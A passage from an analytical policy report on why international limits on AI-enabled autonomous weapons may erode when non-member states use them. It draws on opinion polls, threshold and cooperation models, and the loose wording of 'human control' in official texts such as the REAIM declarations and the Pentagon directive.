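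Carpenter has the better argument on the legal question, because people can accept a practical argument for an act and still think it is wrong. But Horowitz's design is more useful for predicting erosion, because a government that wants to abandon a limit will talk about the enemy's weapons rather than use neutral wording.

Carpenter's complaint about bias applies here too. In a real debate, opponents of the weapons would answer the government, so the shift would probably be smaller than in Horowitz's experiment. Carpenter cites research on torture by Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and their collaborators, who found that scenarios favourable to torture swayed some Americans, but a majority stayed opposed throughout the Bush administration.

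Survey experiments may also change the attitudes they are meant to measure. Carpenter and two co-authors later found that experiments of this type can make respondents more tolerant of war crimes, possibly because offering a forbidden act as an option makes it seem acceptable. A minister who presented the act as an option on television might have a similar effect, so this is a bigger problem for measuring what people believe than for predicting how they would react.

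### How far opinion moves

Two American polls indicate the size of the shift. In August 2018, Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 adult internet users, "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" It then asked again, adding the condition "if we know adversaries already are developing them". Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* describes a similar pair of questions that Gallup asked in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in technology. The first was about AI-enabled autonomous weapons, and the second was about the case in which other nations developed them first.

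| Poll | Support | Support if others develop them | Oppose | Oppose if others develop them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brookings, 2018 | 30% | 45% | 39% | 25% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | 39% | 53% | 48% | 32% |

In both polls, support rose by about 15 points, opposition fell by about a third, and the share of undecided people barely changed. The polls were almost seven years apart and asked about different things, so the close match may be partly coincidence. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that Gallup questioned 3,128 adults and that strong support roughly doubled to 25 percent. The headline overstates the result, since Gallup's condition referred to other nations in general rather than China, and about a third of Americans still opposed the weapons.

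These figures could be too high because Brookings, and apparently Gallup, asked the two questions one after the other. People may then treat the new information in the second question as a reason to change their answer. A randomised experiment avoids this by showing each person only one version.

They could also be too low. In Gallup's poll, 87 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. Many of those who opposed the weapons must already have assumed that rivals were working on something similar, so they learned little from the second question. Footage of a rival's autonomous weapons in combat might sway them more than a hypothetical about development.

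Whether a shift of this size produces a majority depends on what people are asked to accept. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll in which only 21 percent of Americans supported both developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while the largest group, 49 percent, preferred research without deployment. Adding the 14 points from Gallup's poll would bring support for deployment to 35 percent, still well short of a majority. If rivals acquire the weapon, a government might therefore have enough public support to build it some time before it has enough to use it.

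### Wanting both the weapon and the treaty

DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, revisited Horowitz's question now that people know more about AI, surveying 2,500 Americans. They told some respondents that rivals, or allies, were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. Either claim raised support for the weapons. But competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

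Fear does not easily explain the effect of the news about allies, since Americans do not need autonomous weapons to defend themselves against an ally such as Britain. The reaction may be closer to imitation, either because development by a friendly democracy makes the weapon look respectable or because people dislike falling behind.

This matters for the A Coruña coalition because the United States, an outsider, is the main ally of many of its members. If Germans react as Americans did, American autonomous weapons could soften German opposition just as Russian ones could. Members could then face domestic pressure to relax a limit even if no enemy had the weapon.

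The most hopeful reading of the result on international limits is that citizens see an assurance game, in which they want the weapon only if the rival has it. Foreign development would then reduce their support for going without the weapon, but not their support for a treaty. Many voters would see no contradiction if their government ordered the weapon and voted for negotiations in the same month. Erosion of the norm would appear in the government's weapons purchases well before it appeared in its UN votes.

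Respondents give up nothing by saying they support cooperation, so their answers may not show much commitment. The researchers detected no effect, but they may have missed a small one because they had to divide 2,500 people among several versions of the survey, which makes small differences hard to detect.

The situation described in the survey also differs from the one coalition members face. A person who hears "global cooperation" probably imagines an agreement that includes China and Russia, but the coalition's problem is that they stay outside. The same person might welcome a treaty that binds everyone and reject one that binds only their own country and its friends. DiGiuseppe and colleagues conclude that security concerns can override opposition to these weapons, and their result on cooperation doesn't suggest that voters would defend a one-sided ban.

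### Why some opponents do not move

Even in the Gallup poll, two thirds of the original opposition remained after people considered foreign development. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) offer an explanation of who changes their mind. They distinguish four kinds of reasoning, based on whether a person holds the attitude as a moral conviction and whether the person cares about the weapon's inherent nature or its results. They tested these categories in two rounds of a large academic survey of Americans. Moral conviction was common, but opponents had different reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

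The number of people who oppose autonomous weapons is a poor guide to how stable that opposition is, because people object for different reasons. Someone who believes that no machine should ever decide to kill a person has no reason to drop that belief because China has built such a machine. Someone who expects the weapons to hit the wrong people might change their mind if the weapons turned out to be accurate, even if their objection is moral. Someone with no moral conviction who worries mainly about cost or effectiveness could be persuaded by a rival's success.

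Some public opposition to autonomous weapons weakens when the weapons are less likely to make errors. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf and colleagues (2023) gave 999 Americans a story about a commander in a UN-mandated counterinsurgency operation who had to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. The five versions of the story differed in each drone's risk of misidentifying its target and in whether they explicitly made officers responsible for civilian deaths. Respondents were averse to the autonomous drone at first, but many switched to it when its risk of error was even slightly lower than the remote-controlled drone's. Making officers explicitly responsible had no detectable effect, and the researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

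Outside defection can therefore push opinion either way. If an outsider's autonomous weapons prove more accurate than piloted drones, opposition among citizens of member states could fall quickly, because the outsider's use would serve as a trial. If the weapons kill a crowd of refugees, opposition could harden. Brookings and Gallup could not measure this difference in their polls because both asked about development and gave respondents no information about what happened when the weapons were used.

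### Evidence from outside the United States

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Earlier American experiments had often used terrorists as the target, which may have inflated approval of autonomous weapons, so the researchers varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They also varied the risk of hitting the wrong target. The Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, reports that people in all four countries reacted similarly to information about risk, while the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

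This counts against the idea that people approve of autonomous weapons mainly because of who the enemy is. But it does not contradict Horowitz or DiGiuseppe, because the researchers varied the type of enemy and not whether the enemy had autonomous weapons. People might have reacted differently to an aggressive state that had them than to one that did not.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every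 country rated that system the least appropriate.

The autonomous system was the least accepted use, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) The question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect a stronger association with principled opposition for an offensive one. People who held that machines should never make life-and-death decisions rated the autonomous system lower, but people's general view of AI's benefits predicted their rating about four times as strongly.

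People who saw AI as riskier were also more supportive of its military use, contrary to what the researchers had expected. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is dangerous may also think their country needs it while adversaries have it. That would fit the American experiments, but a single survey cannot establish cause. People who see AI as powerful may instead rate both its risks and its uses highly.

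The survey also allows a rough check on whether exposure to a rival matters. If fear of a particular outsider drives opinion, distrust of Russia should matter most in Finland, which borders it. But each one-point decrease in trust in Russia was associated with about 0.05 points more support for military AI in Finland, the same as in Italy and Spain, which are far from Russia. Even between complete trust and complete distrust, the difference in support would be only about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. The Finnish estimate is imprecise, perhaps because few Finns trust Russia, so this is only weak evidence that exposure doesn't matter.

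### Members and non-members in the samples

Almost none of this evidence shows what happens to opinion in a member state when an outsider defects. Horowitz's experiments and the Brookings poll predate the REAIM declarations. The United States had endorsed the 2023 and 2024 declarations by 2025, when Gallup polled Americans and DiGiuseppe and colleagues published their American results. But the declarations ban no weapon, and few respondents are likely to have known about them.

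In these surveys, no respondents in committed states were asked what their government should do if it had accepted a limit and a rival had not. Germany, which was in both international samples, has endorsed the A Coruña declaration, as have Britain, France and Finland. Jungherr's survey took place the month before the A Coruña summit. Brazil was among the states that proposed treaty negotiations in 2018 and again in 2026.

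Citizens of a member state could react less to foreign development than Americans did, because some people dislike breaking a promise even when they want what it rules out. Their opposition may also start higher. In December 2020, Ipsos surveyed 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), 62 percent of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21 percent supported it. Amnesty International USA reported that in an earlier Ipsos survey for the same campaign, opposition was 74 percent in South Korea, now an A Coruña endorser. If foreign development reduced that by a third, as it did in the United States, about half of South Koreans would still be opposed.

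### Whether officials respond to opinion

Public opinion can shift without affecting policy. The best evidence that officials pay attention to it again comes from a nuclear experiment. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports a survey of members of the British parliament and government employees in Britain and the United States. These officials were significantly more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a country without them when the public supported it. Public support also affected whether they believed that national leaders would order a strike.

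Related studies had similar results. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found in 2022 that seeing polling data changed senior politicians' views on international issues, and Erik Lin-Greenberg found in 2021 that public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. These findings suggest that if opposition to autonomous weapons fell, some officials would feel freer to support them. But officials in a survey answer a hypothetical question, usually after seeing a poll result. In office they also deal with allies, budgets and lawyers, and often have no poll on the decision they face.

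The diplomatic record gives less reason to rely on voters to protect the norm. In November 2018, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States indicated that they would not support negotiations on a treaty. The Ipsos survey that Amnesty reported found majorities against autonomous weapons in three of those countries (59 percent in Russia, 74 percent in South Korea and 52 percent in the United States). Russia's government has little reason to fear its voters on this issue, but South Korea and the United States are democracies. Respondents there could express opposition without giving anything up, on a subject they rarely think about, and their opposition evidently did not worry either government enough to change its position.

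If majority opposition did not push these governments towards a ban, a drop in opposition may do little to make members leave one. Public opinion probably matters most when a decision is visible and contested, as when a parliament votes on leaving a treaty. Even then, politicians may be shaping opinion rather than following it, an influence Horowitz stresses in the case of unfamiliar weapons. A government that has already decided it wants the weapon can publicise the rival's programme and then cite the polls as justification.

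Voters may have less of a say over autonomous weapons than they did over landmines. Countries that left the landmine treaty did so through their parliaments, but voters may never hear that a defence ministry has changed the software in its drones.

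## Imitation: how repeated use by others changes what seems normal

A member may relax a norm even when it faces no greater threat and its voters have not asked for a change. Suppose nobody expects an attack on Spain and its generals see no new need for autonomous weapons. If a dozen respectable armies use such weapons for several years, Spanish officials may come to think of them as ordinary, and later as acceptable. This would reduce S and V in the condition for staying, while leaving p × B unchanged.

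Even careful officials could come to see using a weapon as normal after other states have used it repeatedly. Years of use without a disaster look like evidence that the weapon is less dangerous than its critics claimed. Critics also find it harder to shame twenty states than two, so each new user loses less standing. But both effects depend on officials noticing the use and thinking that the user's conduct is relevant to their own.

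### Granovetter's thresholds

Sociologists have a model for choices that depend on how many others have already made them. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses the example of a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person does. Someone with a threshold of 0 will break a window alone, while a cautious citizen might wait for 80 others.

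If each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before they join, and the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, then everyone riots. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. A newspaper would report a radical mob in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

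In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when r no longer changes. The average threshold says little about where that happens. Granovetter took 100 people with an average threshold of 25 and varied how widely their thresholds were spread around it, using a normal distribution. As the spread grew, the final number of rioters crept up to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2 it jumped to nearly 100.

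People in this model join when the benefits exceed the costs, rather than copying blindly, and both depend on how many others have joined. A government's threshold could therefore reflect moral reassurance, safety in numbers or a military need to match its rivals. If members abandoned a norm one after another, the sequence alone would not show that imitation was the cause.

### Ten members and two outsiders

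Suppose ten members have promised not to use autonomous weapons, and two non-members use them. Each member has a threshold, the number of states it must see using the weapons before it breaks its promise. The thresholds are 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 11.

If members count the two outsiders as peers, the member with a threshold of 2 starts using the weapon at once. Three states now use it, so the member with a threshold of 3 follows, and then the next. After nine members have started, eleven states use the weapon, which meets the last member's threshold.

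If the second-lowest threshold is 4 instead of 3, the first member still abandons the norm, but that makes only three users, so the other nine keep to it. If members do not regard the outsiders as peers, they count no users, and all ten keep to the norm.

| Members' thresholds | Whom members count | Members that give way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 … 11 | outsiders and members equally | 10 |
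| 2, 4, 4, 5 … 11 | outsiders and members equally | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 … 11 | members only | 0 |
| 2, 4, 4, 5 … 11 | outsiders once, members twice | 10 |

The outsiders do the same thing in all four rows. Whether the norm survives depends on whom the members compare themselves with and on small gaps in the thresholds that no observer could see beforehand.

The last row adapts an example from Granovetter, who supposed that friends might influence a person twice as much as strangers. In his example, someone with a threshold of 50 percent sees 48 of 100 people rioting and stays out. If 20 of the 100 are friends and 15 of those have joined, counting friends twice gives 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. Similarly, the first of the ten members to give way counts as two to the other members. Adding the two outsiders makes four, so the norm's collapse continues past the gap that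 had stopped it.

The first member to defect could do more damage than the outsiders that prompted it, and how much damage it does depends on which member it is. Suppose each member has a threshold, the number of other members it must see using AI in the prohibited way before it does the same. Members ignore outsiders, but two drop the norm because they fear an invasion. If those two had the lowest thresholds, 2 and 3, nobody follows, because the next member needs to see four users. If they had the highest, 10 and 11, all the others follow. Losing committed members is more damaging because the easily swayed members, who would have left early anyway, are still there to follow their example.

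Real governments' thresholds shift, because ministers change and governments misread each other and act on impulse. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness to the behaviour of individuals in Granovetter's model and found that cascades then depended less on small changes in the thresholds. One nervous coalition member is therefore less likely to bring down the whole norm, but a gap in the thresholds also protects the norm less, since some government may break it by chance before its threshold is reached.

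### Matching what others give

Laboratory experiments show that many people adjust their restraint to that of others. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 Zurich students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens, worth real money, to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained. If all four gave everything, each would end up with 32 tokens instead of 20, but any one of them would do better still by giving nothing while the others gave.

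Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The group played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Half of the students, 22 of them, gave more when the others gave more, though they usually gave a little less than the others' average, and only four matched it exactly. Thirteen gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Six matched the others up to about half of the tokens and then gave less.

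Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively suggest that contributions usually fall when groups play repeatedly because a few people give nothing, conditional cooperators give less in response, and then the conditional cooperators respond to each other's lower contributions.

A small calculation shows how one defector can do this. Suppose three players each give 10 tokens in the first round and afterwards match the average of what the other three players gave in the previous round, while the fourth always gives nothing. The three would each give 6.7 tokens in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth. If they compared themselves only with each other, they would keep giving 10. Players in the real experiment could not make that comparison, because the table listed only the average of all three other players.

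Unlike these students, governments have made public promises and can condemn a defector, which may slow the decline. They also have more to lose than the students, who risked a few tokens. The experiment supports the modest claim that many people will keep up a costly practice if others do, and will cut back when others cut back, even if their own payoffs haven't changed.

### Tipping a convention

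In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues studied how a minority can overturn a settled practice. They formed ten online groups of about 20 to 30 people. In each round, pairs of players saw a picture of a face and earned money if they both proposed the same name for it. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people instructed to push a different one and never give in. When these people made up roughly a quarter of the group or more, most of the others switched. Smaller minorities failed, and in one case the difference between failure and success was a single person.

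The one-quarter figure does not transfer to diplomacy. The players in Centola's game had no reason to prefer one name to another and earned money only by matching, but a state that thinks a weapon is wrong gains little from copying the states that use it. Allies are a partial exception, since armies that fight together benefit from similar equipment and procedures. A coalition member whose forces train with American ones is in a position somewhat closer to the players' than, say, Mexico is.

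Both experiments also put the defectors inside the group. The free riders in Zurich shared a pot with everyone else, and Centola's players could not tell the stubborn minority from ordinary participants. Outside defection differs because everyone knows that the defector never accepted the rule.

In *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (2009), Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely had students at Carnegie Mellon University solve puzzles and report their own scores for money. An actor claimed to have finished impossibly early and left with the full payment. The others cheated more when he appeared to be a fellow student and less when he wore a rival university's T-shirt. This result needs independent confirmation, because a journal later retracted another paper co-written by Gino and Ariely after other researchers found signs of fabricated data in it. Cheating on a puzzle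 is also very different from buying weapons.

If the finding holds, though, outside defection could strengthen a norm when members dislike the defector. A Polish or Finnish minister might keep a rule partly to show that the country is unlike Russia, but has no such wish to distinguish it from the United States, another outsider. In the survey by DiGiuseppe and colleagues, news about allies' weapons raised support just as news about rivals' weapons did.

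### Whom governments treat as peers

The landmine treaty gives some indication of whose conduct governments consider when judging what is normal. Russia, China, India and the United States have all stayed outside it, yet it kept gaining members, and none left for more than two decades. Either most members did not take these outsiders as a guide to acceptable conduct, or they would have abandoned the norm only if many more states had ignored it. Both explanations are reassuring about whether a norm can survive when outside states ignore it.

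The exits of 2025 are a better test of whether members follow each other. The five states gave notice so close together that it looks as if each exit prompted the next, but they also faced the same enemy, so it is hard to tell whether they were imitating each other or acting out of fear. Norway's government, which also borders Russia and is close to all five, said that year that it would stay. One such case cannot rule out that exits spread slowly, but it is evidence against the idea that members automatically follow their friends out.

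The United States endorsed the Seoul political declaration on AI but not the later A Coruña one, which fewer states endorsed. Some governments may have taken the American absence as permission to stay away. Slow paperwork may also explain some of the drop, as may fear of annoying an ally, though that would be pressure rather than imitation. Still, a friendly outsider seems to have more influence than a hostile one, since 61 states endorsed the Seoul declaration even though Russia had been absent from every summit.

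### Standards that nobody debated

So far, this report has described norms weakening because governments watched each other and made a choice. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) describe a less visible process. They argue that armed forces also create standards by designing, testing and using weapons, and they object that scholars usually look for norms in public debate.

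Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of norm. A fundamental norm concerns what is morally or legally right, such as sparing civilians. A procedural norm concerns what works in an organisation, such as hitting a target quickly without losing soldiers. An army adopts a weapon because it is efficient, then writes manuals and trains people around it until its use is routine. People outside the army may then come to see the practice as right as well as useful, especially when it protects their own troops. Diplomats who later discuss a limit are therefore arguing against an established practice.

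Bode and Huelss's main example is American drone strikes. The United States used armed drones against suspected terrorists abroad and defended some strikes by claiming that the state where the target was hiding was "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. Bode and Huelss argue that this practice made further drone use harder to challenge, even though they do not think it met the requirements of customary law. They cite a 2013 poll in which 75 percent of American voters approved of such strikes.

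They cite older machines as examples of autonomy. The Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area, finds a target and destroys it by crashing into it. Press reports said Azerbaijan used one against a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. South Korea has used a sentry robot, the SGR-A1, with sensors and an automatic firing system on its border with North Korea. It is unclear how easily soldiers could let the robot fire without approval.

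Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, adds that "normal" can mean common or proper, and that repetition can turn one into the other. She also stresses that much of the practice happens out of public view. This seems hard to reconcile with the threshold model, in which a state reacts only after seeing others use the weapon. Both can be true if some people within a state see the practice and others don't. Officers learn what other armies do from joint exercises, arms fairs and sales brochures. A member's armed forces could therefore change their idea of normal practice years before its diplomats or voters noticed.

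One weakness of Bode and Huelss's argument is that it counts functional standards such as efficiency as norms. On that definition, any weapon that many armies find useful creates a new norm almost automatically. Showing that the new norm erodes the older one would require separate evidence that people who used to object to the practice now accept it.

Coalition members also helped set these standards. Bode and Huelss's list of existing systems includes the Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun that can shoot down incoming missiles without direct human intervention. South Korea, which built the SGR-A1, later started the REAIM summits with the Netherlands. If old practices have lowered expectations of human control, members contributed to that decline before there was any declaration to endorse.

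### The test in Ukraine

Bode's research project, AutoNorms, has since compared military practice with the UN talks. *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, the project's CORDIS summary for the European Commission, covers work up to January 2025. The researchers found that air defence systems, guided missiles and similar weapons had led states to treat a reduced human role in specific decisions to use force as "appropriate" and "normal". In the UN talks, some states ignored these weapons, others argued that they were irrelevant because they had human operators, and others praised them as good practice. None of these states examined whether the operators had enough control, which matters for how the meaning of human control changes.

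The war in Ukraine has provided many more examples. By the time of that report, both sides had used loitering munitions with some autonomy in targeting. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets by itself. The next month the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, which let a drone keep following a target after it loses contact with its pilot. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) write in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that battlefield-tested AI is already spreading, and they list the erosion of norms as one of the factors linking smaller wars to larger dangers.

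This supports the first half of Bode and Huelss's argument, that practice outpaces debate, but is weaker evidence for the second half. Ukraine and Russia have an obvious military reason to use such drones, because jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. Either army would probably have wanted them even if no one else had used them. Kempkey and colleagues describe an exchange of military knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but a weapon can spread among these states without any coalition member becoming more willing to accept it.

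Members' public positions give little sign so far that they now accept uses of AI they once rejected. Twenty months after the period covered by the AutoNorms summary, 163 states voted for negotiations on an instrument. Ukraine endorsed the A Coruña declaration while fighting with AI-guided drones, which the declaration allows. Bode and Huelss could plausibly reply that votes reflect the fundamental norm, while the change they describe happens in procurement and training. That would make their claim hard to check from outside.

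Uncertainty about what the drones do may also slow imitation. Governments that believe the reports about Russia will think at least one state is using fully autonomous weapons, while others will think none is. If a state outside the coalition announced that its drones chose human targets without approval, and defended this as lawful, members would agree that at least one state was using them. Open use is therefore likely to do more damage through imitation than secret or disputed use, even if the secret use is more extensive.

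### Disagreement that nobody voices

A norm can look secure because people who disagree with it keep quiet. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz, 2022) tries to measure this hidden disagreement with list experiments. One group of respondents sees a list of harmless statements and reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, here one about using chemical weapons. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.05, about 25 percent must agree with the sensitive one, although no individual has admitted it.

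In three such experiments, between 10 and 17 percent of Americans concealed their view on the use of chemical weapons when asked directly. A summary published by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022) puts open support at about 10 percent and hidden support at about 15 percent. By these figures, an ordinary poll would have missed more than half of supporters.

Blair and colleagues compare this with Timur Kuran's explanation of why revolutions surprise everyone. Citizens who hate a regime pretend to support it because dissent is dangerous, so nobody knows how many others are pretending. Once a few speak up safely, the rest quickly follow.

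The same could happen among governments. Suppose ten members all defend a limit on autonomous weapons in public, but four privately think it pointless. The first will say so once an outsider makes the case openly, the second once one member has spoken, the third once two have, and the fourth once three have. A speech in Washington or Moscow could then lead all four to speak within months. Observers would think the four had suddenly stopped believing in the limit, when the outsider had only made it easier for them to say what they already thought.

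The chemical weapons figures also show that such a collapse can be partial. If every American in the sample had answered honestly, about three quarters would still not have supported using the weapons. In the invented coalition, the other six members believe in the limit, so the cascade stops once the insincere members have left.

Hidden public support is probably a smaller problem for autonomous weapons, because supporting them carries little shame, as the many open supporters in Gallup's poll suggest. Governments have more reason to hide their support, since voting with a large majority at the UN pleases campaigners and commits them to nothing. So far, few have openly followed the American example, and only four other states joined the United States in voting against negotiations in October 2026.

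That may be because dissenters have not needed to speak. The Geneva talks work by consensus, and Russia and the United States have been willing to object. A member that privately dislikes the idea of a treaty can support it in every speech, confident that someone else will block it. Others would learn its real position only if the supporters moved the negotiations to a forum without a veto and asked it to sign.

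## How members keep the rule and loosen its meaning

A government that wants a forbidden weapon can often find a reading of the rule that permits the weapon, without leaving the coalition or lying about what its army does. This usually begins when officers in an army under pressure ask whether the rule's key term covers what they want to do. Government lawyers find a narrower meaning that fits the wording, and the army fields the system. The government still endorses the rule and says, perhaps sincerely, that it complies. If the other members do not object, the next government with the same problem can cite the first one's reading as accepted practice.

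### A cheaper option than leaving

The condition for staying compared two options, keeping the rule and abandoning it. Dilution is a third. Suppose a narrow reading gives a member 80 percent of the weapon's military gain, because its army still accepts some limits, and costs it only 20 percent of S + V, because few people notice. With the same invented numbers as before, and S + V at 5, the net gain from each option is:

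| Situation | Keep the rule | Read it narrowly | Leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure 2%, B = 60 | 0 | −0.04 | −3.8 |
| Exposure 2%, B = 100 | 0 | 0.6 | −3 |
| Exposure 10%, B = 60 | 0 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Exposure 10%, B = 100 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

At an exposure of 2 percent, the rival's use of the weapon gives the member far too little reason to leave, but it makes the narrow reading slightly better than honest compliance. In this example, a member starts to dilute the rule once p × B passes 1.25, a quarter of the pressure that would make leaving worthwhile. Even the members most afraid of war do better by diluting the rule than by leaving, so a count of withdrawals could miss most of the norm's erosion.

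All of this assumes that diluting the rule does a member less harm than withdrawing. If the harm were equal, leaving would be the better choice, since it brings the whole military gain. Members' room to dilute a rule also depends on its wording. The states that left the landmine treaty had little room to reinterpret it because it defines the banned mines precisely, while the term "human control" leaves much more room.

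### What the official texts require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. It defines them by their ability to select and engage targets unaided, as CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes, but it does not ban them. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review some systems before the military develops or fields them. An American official can therefore approve a fully autonomous weapon without violating the directive.

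REAIM's wording on human control has weakened. Endorsers of the 2024 Seoul text called for measures relating to human judgement and control over the use of force. Spain's Foreign Ministry later summarised this as "meaningful human control", which somewhat overstates the text. The phrase "human control" does not appear in the A Coruña text, REAIM (2026). Its endorsers agree that AI decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it, and that human involvement should be "appropriate" given factors such as the operational context, the technology, and the operator's training and fatigue.

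The first of those commitments covers decision-support software, which advises a person, so it may not apply to a drone that picks its own target. The second does apply, but a commander could cite heavy jamming or exhausted operators as reasons for less human involvement. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, found that the text left out three of the five core recommendations of REAIM's own expert commission.

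Some standards are stricter. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would apply in every context. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Both standards would rule out a drone that a commander sends to an area to find and attack soldiers by itself, which a looser standard might allow.

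| Standard | Human role | The drone in this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US directive | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | Allowed after review |
| REAIM, 2026 | Involvement appropriate to the context | Probably allowed |
| ICRC proposal | No autonomous attacks on people | Forbidden |
| Ukrainian ministry rules | A person verifies the target | Forbidden |

A government can also narrow the definition of the weapon without changing what "control" means. In 2017 British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent, and Britain said it had no plans to develop autonomous weapons. No machine at the time could do this, so Britain gave up almost nothing by giving that assurance. A House of Lords committee complained the next year that the definition differed from those of other governments.

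Ingvild Bode said in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026) that the bans China proposed in the UN talks were so narrow that they left out much of what armies already do. China is outside the A Coruña coalition, but a member could borrow its definition of what is banned.

### Ten seconds to approve a target

A rule that a person must approve every target may achieve little if that person has no time to think. Bode has studied air defence systems in which the machine identifies a target and a human supervisor approves or rejects it. The supervisor sometimes has as little as ten seconds, which Bode considers hardly enough to check the machine's conclusion independently. She worries that supervisors approve targets without checking them, while everyone else is reassured that a human is "in the loop".

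Suppose two armies use a system that proposes 100 targets, five of which are mistakes. An operator in the first army has time to examine each target and might reject four of the five, while an operator in the second has ten seconds per target and may approve all 100. Both armies can truthfully report that a person approved every strike, although only the first army's review would have stopped most of the mistaken ones.

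The problem is older than recent AI. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. Bode found such friendly-fire accidents useful to her research because they prompted armies to disclose how the systems worked.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, called the human-in-the-loop idea "a nonsensical argument" in an interview with UNITED24 Media. He thinks operators almost always come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a pilot who watches a truck for several minutes before marking it as a target has a real chance to notice that it is an ambulance.

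Quick approvals also have a reasonable defence. Nobody can deliberate over a missile that will arrive in twenty seconds, so people have to exercise control earlier, by deciding where, when and at what kinds of object the system may fire. Bode herself wants control built in during design and testing. Early control works reasonably well for a naval gun that fires only at fast objects over open sea. It works less well for a drone over a town, where a truck that carried soldiers at launch may be carrying refugees by the time the drone strikes. A member that wanted to loosen the rule could use the same defence, claiming that its engineers had exercised control at the factory and nobody needed to look at the target.

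### What Ukraine's drones do

Ukraine endorsed the 2026 text while at war with Russia, a non-member. At the UN in May 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations put human control first but said Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to Hiebert in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

Ukrainian officials have been fairly frank too. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, described autonomy as the next stage of warfare. Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026) reports that in April Kyrylo Budanov, head of the president's office, called for drones that can identify targets independently. By June Fedorov was defence minister, and dev.ua's *Fedorov* quotes him predicting that "cheap drones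 will search for targets and destroy them".

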